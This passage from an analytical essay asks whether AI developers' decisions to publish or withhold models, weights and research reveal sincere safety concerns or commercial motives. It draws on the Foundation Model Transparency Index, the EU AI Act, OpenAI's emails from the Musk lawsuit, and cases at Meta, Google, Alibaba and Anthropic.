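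In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in 2024, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that even the most open AI systems do little to spread power, though they granted that open systems can be easier to inspect, reuse and extend. Building and running AI at scale also takes computing power, data, human labour and programming tools, and a few companies dominate most of these. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, two free toolkits for building AI. Outsiders who use them learn the companies' methods and produce work that fits easily into the companies' products. Widder, Whittaker and West also argued that companies use the language of openness to fend off regulation and entrench their position.

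This is a strong objection to a developer that says it is democratising AI. It is weaker against one that claims only to be sharing a useful model, since releasing weights cannot also give people data centres. The objection partly applies to the 2026 letter. Its signatories promised that open weights would keep the gains of AI from concentrating in a few hands, and they included companies that sell the chips and cloud services on which open models run.

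### Do developers of open-weight models disclose more about everything else?

If releasing weights reflected a general commitment to openness, developers who release them should also disclose more about their data, tests and policies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides a way to check this. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, based on the flagship model each had in May 2025. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

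Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The fall partly reflects a harder test, because the researchers had replaced or tightened most of the indicators. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

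The five companies with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points, against about 35 for the eight with closed ones, and they led in all three groups of indicators. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole lead. The other three open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged about 30. The median score was 32 for open developers and 37 for closed ones.

The kind of information matters more than the total. The following table compares those three open developers with four large closed ones, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using averages of the scores that Wan and colleagues published.

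| Subject | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta | Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model, such as its architecture | 75% | 6% |
| Computing power used | 26% | 6% |
| Size and content of the training data | 20% | 0% |
| Risks and how the company tested for them | 13% | 45% |
| Safeguards in the model | 7% | 65% |
| Monitoring after release | 10% | 57% |

The open developers disclosed more about the model itself and how they made it, though almost any usable release reveals some of this, such as the architecture. They disclosed far less than the closed developers about risks and safeguards, even though only the closed developers could withdraw a model that proved dangerous. Anyone who took the open developers' published weights as a sign of candour about safety would have been misled. But none of the four closed developers disclosed anything in the index's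 category on the size and content of training data.

How much a company discloses may depend more on its customers than on its release policy. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and Writer scored 72 with a closed model. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for details about data and risks because they take on some of the risk themselves. Here too, commercial pressure may explain disclosure as much as character does.

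With only 13 companies, one unusual firm can change an average a great deal, as IBM did. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek prepared one. Some of the gap may therefore reflect effort, or information in Chinese that the team missed, though a Chinese speaker made an additional search. All 100 indicators count equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use as for disclosing its safety tests. The index records whether a company disclosed something, not whether the disclosure was true. It also classifies companies by their flagship models, so OpenAI and Mistral count as closed although both have released the weights of some of their other models.

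Ten more companies declined to take part or did not reply. The researchers did not say which company gave which reason. Nvidia and Microsoft were among those that declined, and a year later they helped lead the campaign for open weights. Both firms later praised transparency without having completed the questionnaire.

### Europe's exemption for open-source models

The European Union's AI Act gives developers a legal incentive to label their models open source. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, including test results, and give information to businesses that build on the model. The Act lifts both duties for models released under a free and open-source licence. Developers of such models who are based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there.

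To qualify, the developer must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish its weights along with information about its architecture and how to use it. The developer may not charge for the model or for a service that people need in order to use it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that restrict companies above a certain number of users, so a licence with a threshold like Llama's would not qualify.

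The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that only very large models reach. Developers of exempt models must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data because, according to the Act's preamble, an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the data.

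Under these conditions, a company can't obtain the exemption by endorsing openness, by publishing code without a model, or by using a licence that shuts out its rivals. It can still qualify without releasing its training data or training code, so European law sets a lower standard for "open source" than Liesenfeld and Dingemanse do.

The exemption also gives companies a reason to release weights whatever their motives, because it saves them paperwork. For smaller models, it removes the duty to document test results for regulators, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed very little about their test results in the index. The lawmakers assumed that publishing the weights is transparent enough, which is reasonable for facts about the architecture. But regulators would have to run their own tests on the published weights to learn about risks the developer may already know of.

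## Developers that changed course on publishing, and their reasons

When a company changes its policy on publishing, observers can look at what else was changing at the time. A developer motivated by safety should share less as its models become more dangerous, while one motivated by profit should share less as sharing becomes worse for its business. Several leading developers have changed course since 2015. For most of them, outsiders have only their public statements, but a lawsuit exposed private emails from OpenAI, so readers can compare what its leaders told the public with what they told each other.

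### What OpenAI's founders promised

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a non-profit research company on 11 December 2015. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. Its certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI (2025) quoted in a court filing, contained a more qualified commitment that the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

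When OpenAI applied for tax-exempt status in 2016, it told the American tax authorities that regularly sharing its research with the public was central to its mission and that it would release software under open-source licences, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also wrote that it did not plan to play any role in developing commercial products.

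*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that the founders had privately discussed limits on openness from the start. In June 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to Elon Musk "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk agreed. That November Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

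Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, sent the best-known email on 2 January 2016. Someone had written to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse, citing a blog post by Scott Alexander, and Musk had forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that Alexander was worried about AI improving very suddenly. If that happened, he wrote, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He thought it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".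 VentureBeat reported that Musk answered "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) quoted this email in a post answering Musk's first lawsuit. The quotation ended just before the remark about recruitment, but OpenAI published the full email alongside the post.

Sutskever's reason for future secrecy is fairly credible because OpenAI had no product to protect in January 2016. Years before secrecy could earn the company any money, he was predicting that danger would make it less open. His reason for being open at the time, recruitment, is less flattering. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded from the email that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. Recruitment is the only benefit of sharing that Sutskever mentioned, and Musk had written a month earlier that the whole point of the founding announcement was "to attract top talent". But Sutskever was answering a question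 about safety in a few lines, and he may have left out benefits that his readers already accepted.

The founders' public statements were incomplete but not false. Neither the announcement nor the passages quoted from the tax application warned that sharing might be temporary. By March 2016 the founders were willing to say so. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted a reply to a fact-checker at Wired magazine who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that doing so was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said publicly that it expected to publish less for reasons of safety and security. A researcher who joined because of the 2015 announcement could fairly complain of having been told only part of the plan, but one who joined after the charter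 could not.

### Dropping the promise of open source

In April 2020, OpenAI amended its certificate of incorporation to say it would "seek to distribute" its technology for the public benefit, and removed the mention of open source. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit subsidiary nine months earlier. In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 without releasing the weights.

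At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's side said it had removed the words because open source would speed up its competitors, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. KTVU dated the removal to 2022, but OpenAI's filing gives April 2020.

A company might publish less to slow its competitors, either because it would then earn more or because it fears that a careless competitor will build dangerous AI first. OpenAI's founders had this fear from the beginning. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". By 2020 OpenAI had reason to act on either motive.

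### Altman's plan for an open model in 2022

In 2022 OpenAI's leaders considered an open release for competitive reasons. They were concerned about Stability AI, a start-up whose image generator, Stable Diffusion, had spread quickly after its open release that August. On 1 October Altman emailed OpenAI's board about open-source strategy. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog.

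Altman proposed creating a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and releasing it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He reasoned that such a release would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

Investors usually expect a new AI company to have something to sell. A start-up that has spent its first money building a GPT-3-class model has little to offer if anyone can download one free from the best-known laboratory. OpenAI would have lost much less by releasing such a model, because GPT-3 was more than two years old and OpenAI had already shown its board the far stronger GPT-4.

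If the free model kept out a rival that would have taken more business than that, OpenAI would have gained revenue by releasing it. In that case, as in the earlier model of the release decision, the developer that cares most about money is the most eager to publish.

Text messages from the same year show that other leaders thought along similar lines. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, reports that Sutskever worried OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and not going far enough to hurt Stability. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, wanted to bring the technology to as many people as possible and thought this would also help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing out a model within weeks merely because Stability was about to open a similar one, and wrote that doing so was not in line with her motivations at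 all.

The quoted passage from Altman's email doesn't mention danger, and the benefits he listed are those that any dominant company would want from a free product. The email can still be read more charitably, because a developer that feared reckless rivals might honestly want fewer of them and fewer powerful open models in circulation. Altman mentioned "extensive discussions" with colleagues, so he may have left out arguments that the board already knew.

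The email is strong evidence against reading such a release as a commitment to openness. Altman wanted to publish a model partly to discourage others from publishing theirs and to keep new competitors from getting funding. Outsiders would have seen a leading laboratory giving away a useful model, and many would have praised it for returning to its founding ideals. They could not have learned about these motives from the files they downloaded.

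OpenAI did not release such a model at the time. Its next open-weight language model after GPT-2 was gpt-oss, released nearly three years after the email. The email shows what OpenAI's chief executive thought a release could achieve, and he was writing to the board, which had the power to question him. It doesn't include the board's reply or explain why the plan lapsed.

### GPT-4 and the return to open weights

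OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's test scores but omitted its size, training data and training methods, as well as the hardware and computing power used. The company cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. It said it planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

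Sutskever was even more candid in an interview with The Verge that week. He said competition was a bigger reason for the secrecy than safety, though he expected safety to become more important. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past, and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

The danger and the commercial stakes had risen at the same time. GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3, so its misuse could do more harm. OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and secured a further $10 billion from Microsoft. In a filing that Heath quotes, Musk's lawyers allege that Microsoft had required OpenAI to generate $100 million in revenue before committing the money.

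An observer can't separate the safety and commercial motives by their timing here, but OpenAI named competition in the report itself. That gives readers some reason to think it was sincere about its grounds for secrecy, because a company that wanted to pass off a business decision as a sacrifice would have cited only safety. However, Sutskever's 2016 email had predicted that OpenAI would become less open because of danger, and when it did, he gave competition as the first reason.

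The next change was toward openness. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower cost. Less than two weeks later Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a new strategy (AFP, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'*, 2025). He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing strategy was not the company's highest priority. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August, after delays that Altman attributed to safety testing and after trying to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it.

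One more open model could add less harm than in 2023, because DeepSeek and others had already published models of similar ability, though AI models in general had not become safer. Those releases were also drawing programmers towards Chinese models, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to offer an open model of its own. OpenAI could therefore have chosen this moment whether it cared only about added harm or only about market share.

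The resemblance to 2022 supports the commercial explanation, since on both occasions OpenAI's leaders turned to open weights when another company's open model was attracting attention. But no email has shown that Altman still hoped in 2025 to keep new companies from raising money. The leadership had also changed by then, with Sutskever and Murati both leaving in 2024, so the company's apparent change of mind may partly reflect the change in people.

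### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in a California court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and sued again in federal court in August. Fortune (2024) reported that his first complaint described OpenAI as "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and claimed he did so on the condition that it would be open source and remain a non-profit.

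Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence for this unclear but strong enough for a trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves while failing to open-source the company's technology as its founding charter required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

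OpenAI replied in its filing that Musk's donations had reached it through intermediaries and carried no binding restrictions. The judge did not accept that the intermediaries took away his right to sue. The certificate's wording also weakens Musk's claim, since a promise to "seek to" open source technology "when applicable" leaves a company considerable freedom.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had known and approved of its plans. It cited his "Yup" of January 2016 as evidence on openness. On the company's structure, OpenAI (2024) published documents showing that Musk had registered a for-profit company in September 2017 as OpenAI's proposed new form. According to OpenAI, he left after failing to get majority ownership and full control.

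Finally, OpenAI pointed to xAI, the competing company Musk started in 2023. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked the jury why he had launched xAI as a for-profit if he believed that advanced AI belonged in an open-source non-profit. Another lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had made its own advanced Grok models open source. "No, but it will," he answered, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. xAI had published the weights of an earlier model, Grok-1, in March 2024. That release may have been sincere, but it also suited Musk's case, because he had first sued OpenAI for being closed less than three weeks earlier.

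Musk's conduct at xAI is relevant to his credibility, since the claim about conditions rested partly on his account of what he had intended, and he stood to gain if a court held back a competitor. It cannot show whether OpenAI kept its word, because OpenAI could have broken a promise even if Musk behaved the same way.

The most damaging document for OpenAI concerned its non-profit status. In September 2017 an adviser told Musk that Brockman wanted to keep the non-profit structure. Two months later Brockman wrote in a private note that he could not say they were committed to it, and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.) Musk's lawyers read this as proof of knowingly false assurances, but it could equally show that Brockman was trying to avoid giving one. Even if the lawyers are right, the note is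 about a promise to remain a charity, and a founder could have been insincere about that but sincere about sharing research.

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered questions about the time limits and never reached the allegations. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal.

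Neither OpenAI's supporters nor its critics can therefore cite the verdict as a finding on whether it acted in good faith. A decision on the merits might not have settled that question either. The judge put two claims to the jury, breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a person can breach a trust after an honest change of mind. Musk's fraud claim bore more directly on whether the founders believed their own assurances. It had survived the January ruling, but the judge did not instruct the jury on it.

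The documents were better evidence of motive than the verdict, but each side published the messages that helped its case. OpenAI chose the ones in its two 2024 posts, and Musk's lawyers had every reason to look for the most damaging of the others.

### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a commercial case for openness in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an open letter published in July 2024 as Meta released the largest of its Llama 3.1 models. He wrote that Apple's control over its phones had limited what Meta could build, and that he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way. He argued that other companies using Llama would develop tools and cheaper ways to run it, which Meta could also use. Because Meta did not sell access to its models, he reasoned, giving them away would not undercut its revenue as it would for a company like OpenAI.

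Zuckerberg also claimed that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. But in April 2024 he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing its models if their abilities changed qualitatively and the company no longer thought releasing them was responsible.

A year later he was more cautious. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, he wrote that AI far beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He also told investors that day that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and that Meta had to ask whether sharing them would mainly help its competitors.

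In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, without publishing its weights. The public could use it through Meta's app and website, and selected partners got a private preview of a service for building it into their own products. Meta said it hoped to open later versions, and it later signed the July letter praising open weights.

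Meta's commercial position had clearly changed between the two letters. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers in April 2025. Meta was also hiring researchers at enormous cost and planning to spend at least $66 billion that year, much of it on data centres. The preview for partners suggests that it was considering selling access, which would remove one of the main reasons Zuckerberg had given for openness. The danger had probably grown too, since models everywhere were becoming more capable. But Zuckerberg did not identify in his 2025 letter any ability that had crossed the line he described to Patel.

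Meta was not necessarily insincere in 2024. Zuckerberg's letter explained that openness suited a company in Meta's position, and Meta changed its policy when that position changed. Readers who thought Meta released Llama purely on principle had overlooked that part of the letter. His safety argument is harder to defend. If wide scrutiny makes open models safer, growing danger should be a reason to publish them. Zuckerberg can reconcile his two statements only by arguing that scrutiny is no longer enough above some level of ability, and he has not said what that level is.

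### Google DeepMind

Google changed its policy on publishing research papers, though most openness demands are more about weights than papers. In 2017, its researchers had published the design of the *transformer*, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. In February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT launched, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company would share its discoveries only after turning them into products, The Washington Post reported later that year.

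In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had further tightened its rules on publishing. Papers on generative AI that the laboratory considered strategic had to wait six months, and authors often had to persuade several staff members before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer paper under these rules. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

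Google's market position explains this change much better than the hazard does. A rival had used an idea Google published to build the most popular AI product in the world, and Google's search business suddenly looked vulnerable. Some papers on new methods may help dangerous projects, but a six-month wait for all strategic papers protects a lead over competitors whether or not a given paper is dangerous.

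Researchers also told the newspaper that the laboratory was reluctant to publish work that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals'. If they were right, this would be stronger evidence about motives than the embargo, because an unflattering comparison rarely helps an attacker. But the claim comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have been annoyed about their own papers. The new policy also doesn't contradict any promise as plain as OpenAI's of 2015. It mainly shows that Google's earlier openness was less of a sacrifice than it looked, since before ChatGPT few people thought a published paper could threaten the company's income.

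### Alibaba

In mid-November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it presented as a rival to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not release the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). This drew attention because other Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight models in the world.

Alibaba's change of course was smaller than it seemed, because the company had already kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max private in 2025 while releasing many smaller models. This mix suits a company that rents out computing power. Free models attract programmers who may later rent its machines, and a stronger closed model gives them something extra to pay for.

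Its best model has surely become more dangerous since early 2025, but danger cannot easily explain a practice that began when the models were much weaker. Earlier the same month, Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing some material on hacking from the training data. If Qwen4-Max is about as capable, the two companies faced a similar hazard and decided differently. They may have disagreed about the risk. They also had different businesses, and Moonshot, the smaller and younger company, had more to gain from the attention an open release attracts.

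### How much a change of course reveals

| Change | Date | Hazard at the time | Market position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops "open source" from its certificate | April 2020 | Growing slowly | New investor, first product about to launch |
| OpenAI withholds details of GPT-4 | March 2023 | Clearly higher | ChatGPT's success, $10 billion from Microsoft |
| OpenAI releases gpt-oss | August 2025 | Less added harm, since similar models were public | Programmers turning to Chinese open models |
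| Meta becomes cautious, then keeps Muse Spark closed | July 2025 to April 2026 | Probably higher | Weak reception of Llama 4, heavy spending |
| Google restricts its papers | 2023 to 2025 | Little changed for most papers | ChatGPT threatens its search business |
| Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed | November 2026 | Higher, but the practice began in 2025 or before | Little changed |

The commercial stakes changed in five of the six cases, but this is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems, because the hazard usually changed too. A more capable model is both more dangerous and more valuable, so sincere and insincere developers have reason to become secretive at about the same time. If, for illustration, 70% of sincere developers and 80% of insincere ones would publish less after such a change, the likelihood ratio is about 0.9. Seeing a developer publish less would then lower an observer's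 estimate that it is sincere only from 50% to about 47%.

Google's restrictions are more informative because its commercial position changed while the hazard of most of its papers did not. None of the six is an example of the opposite case, a developer that became more secretive as its models grew more dangerous, though it had nothing to gain commercially. Sutskever's 2016 email comes closest, but it was only a prediction.

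A company may also change course because it has learned something. In 2015 nobody knew how capable language models would become, how much they would cost to train or how people would misuse them. A developer could sincerely have favoured publishing everything then and sincerely oppose it now. But a company could also claim to have learned something to excuse a decision it made for money. The explanation is more believable if the developer can point to the evidence that changed its mind, and if it applies the lesson where doing so loses it money. Zuckerberg's caution in 2025 has so far met neither condition. Sutskever's admission that OpenAI had been wrong is more consistent with his earlier views, since he had expected since 2016 that the company would become less open, but the secrecy he was defending also protected its lead.

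Six changes at four companies are too few to support a general rule. They are also not a fair sample, because people notice companies that reverse themselves more than those that have kept the same publishing policy, whether open or closed, for years. The evidence is uneven too. OpenAI's leaders look calculating partly because a court case made their messages public. Outsiders know about the decisions at Meta, Google and Alibaba mostly from announcements, interviews and leaks, and have no comparable emails to check for a plan like Altman's.

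## Whether withholding a model shows sincerity

Some people reverse the critics' test and treat a developer that withholds a dangerous model as sincere about safety. In the earlier payoff model, a refusal to publish is evidence of sincerity when the expected harm is large compared with the lost revenue. But the payoff model omitted the commercial benefit of refusing. A developer that announces its AI model is too dangerous to publish also tells customers, investors and recruits that it has built something powerful. If that is worth more than the lost sales, a developer that cares nothing about the danger will make the same announcement.

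OpenAI faced this suspicion in 2019 over GPT-2, and Anthropic faced it in 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview. In between, Anthropic held back a chatbot with very little publicity.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could write coherent paragraphs. In its February 2019 announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI listed fake news, spam and fake accounts among the misuses it feared. It released a much smaller version and the code for generating text with it. OpenAI called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

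OpenAI then published larger versions over nine months in a *staged release*. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions on a scale up to 10.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

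Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity within a day or two of the announcement. Jeremy Howard (2019), a co-founder of fast.ai, reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, and that some saw no reason for the secrecy except to generate hype. He thought the researchers were wrong to dismiss the model, because the hardest step in technology is often showing that something can be done, but he also set out a case for releasing it.

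Howard estimated that renting 80 graphics processors for a month would cost about $50,000, and that trial and error might double that. A foreign government that wanted to disrupt an election could easily spend $100,000 on its own copy of the model, but small organisations could not. The only practical defence he could see was for many people to use the same tools to detect disinformation and answer it. But secrecy gave everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, and he did not want to encourage AI researchers to release threats without warning. He concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should publish the model.

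When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat and that determined people could build such a model themselves. Other developers had released larger models since August, so the last months of delay protected hardly anyone. OpenAI had kept to its schedule because it wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

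Delaying the full release of GPT-2 cost OpenAI almost no revenue because it had no product to sell in 2019. The delay brought it a great deal of press attention, but also criticism from the kind of researchers it wanted to hire. With so little money at stake, the delay is weak evidence of sincerity.

OpenAI's later conduct is somewhat better evidence of sincerity. If the company had wanted only headlines, it already had them by the end of February. It did not need to report that its largest model was barely more convincing than the one before, or that nobody seemed to have misused it. Those findings made GPT-2 look less dangerous than the headlines had. OpenAI had also predicted in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, so the fear was not new. Still, the updates kept the company in the news, and the November post ended with an invitation to apply for jobs.

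The fear turned out to be premature. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later joined Anthropic, revisited the decision to withhold GPT-2 in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He compared the decision to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. Willison noted that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20.

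### Leahy's unreleased copy

Two master's students with no experience in language modelling soon replicated the model that OpenAI was keeping private and published their version. In *OpenGPT-2*, they argued that many others could do the same, and that such models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

Connor Leahy, another student, made the opposite choice. He had trained his own copy of GPT-2 for about a week on chips that Google lent to researchers, and his technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, linked to the code and instructions for rebuilding the training data. He planned to release the full model on 1 July 2019. Before that date, he published a long essay explaining why and asked anyone who disagreed to try to change his mind.

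OpenAI staff talked with Leahy for an hour without persuading him. He changed his mind after speaking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Leahy still believed most of what he had written about GPT-2, but he now thought that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that developers needed shared habits of caution before then. He argued that researchers should be able to delay a release without ridicule, even if their fears prove wrong. Otherwise each would feel pressure to publish before the others, and safety would suffer.

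His argument is also an objection to openness demands. If critics punish a developer for a sincere but mistaken delay, other developers will be less willing to delay when the danger is real. But a developer that wanted to use safety as an excuse would also welcome leniency, so leniency makes sense only if somebody eventually checks whether the fears were justified.

Leahy gave up little by withholding his copy of GPT-2, which turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had published. He agreed that withholding it was symbolic. Sceptics suggested that attention from well-known researchers had flattered him, and that a principled refusal looked better than releasing a disappointing model. But he had invited objections before he knew the model was weak, and he explained exactly which of his views had changed. The refusal is decent evidence that he cared about trust between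 developers, but he did not claim to think GPT-2 was dangerous, and the refusal is no evidence that he did.

### Anthropic's delay of Claude in 2022

Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not release it until 2023. *Decoding Intentions*, CSET's October 2023 brief, used the delay as an example of a costly signal from a private company. It argued that by waiting until a competitor had launched a similar product, Anthropic had shown that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off. The brief classed the revenue Anthropic might lose as an installment cost.

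CSET contrasted this with the *system card* for GPT-4, a report on the model's risks that OpenAI published alongside it. Researchers had found the card useful, but CSET thought it had done less to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

The comparison of costs is fair, because a company can publish a system card and sell the model on the same day, whereas one that delays a product may lose customers for good. But CSET also wrote that Anthropic's motive was to promote industry norms and not to gain market share later. The delay alone could not show that, since a small company might also wait because its product was unreliable or it lacked the computers to serve many users.

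According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Dario Amodei told an interviewer in February 2026 that Anthropic had withheld Claude because it feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had lost the lead in consumer AI because of it.

The loss that matters for judging sincerity is the one Anthropic expected in 2022, before anyone had seen how popular a chatbot could become, not the one apparent in hindsight. If it expected to lose only a few months of modest sales, withholding the model is weaker evidence of its priorities than the eventual loss suggests.

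Publicity is a weaker explanation for withholding Claude than for withholding GPT-2. Few people outside the industry knew that Claude existed in 2022, so Anthropic could not have expected much immediate praise for withholding it. A company looking for attention would more likely have demonstrated the chatbot publicly and then announced that it wouldn't release it. Anthropic did benefit from the story later and may have foreseen this, but a better reputation that might come in a year or two would have been worth much less to it than customers.

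It is doubtful that the delay slowed anyone. Amodei said only that the world "probably" gained a few months. Some observers believe that OpenAI employees had heard about Claude's abilities, and one estimated a roughly 30% chance that this helped prompt OpenAI to build ChatGPT. Others replied that ChatGPT's public launch still started the rush. Even if the sceptics are right and the delay failed, the developer may have been sincere in trying to prevent a race.

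The delay also did not commit Anthropic to anything afterwards. Some people left conversations with the company believing it would train leading models for safety research but release only models weaker than its competitors'. By 2026 it was selling the most capable models it had ever offered.

### The dispute between Altman and Toner

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET brief, sat on OpenAI's board. According to a New York Times report that Al-Sibai summarises in *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, Sam Altman complained to her about the brief. He told colleagues by email that it endangered OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach, and that criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the brief as academic work on policy.

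The New Yorker reported that Altman then tried to have Toner removed, and that board members comparing notes found he had misrepresented some of them as supporting this. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* reports that Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within five days and Toner lost her seat. In her later account, reported by Fortune (2024), she said the situation had reached a crisis after the brief, but that the board had been losing confidence for years in what Altman told it.

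Altman's reported complaint was about damage to OpenAI, so it doesn't help settle whether CSET had judged Claude's delay correctly. But it does show that he thought a few paragraphs praising a rival's restraint could hurt his company. A reputation for caution therefore had some commercial value by late 2023, and a company that withheld a model after that could expect to profit from the publicity.

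### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It published a 244-page system card but did not put the model on general sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI article, points out that Anthropic had never published a system card for a model it was not offering commercially.

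Selected organisations got access through Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

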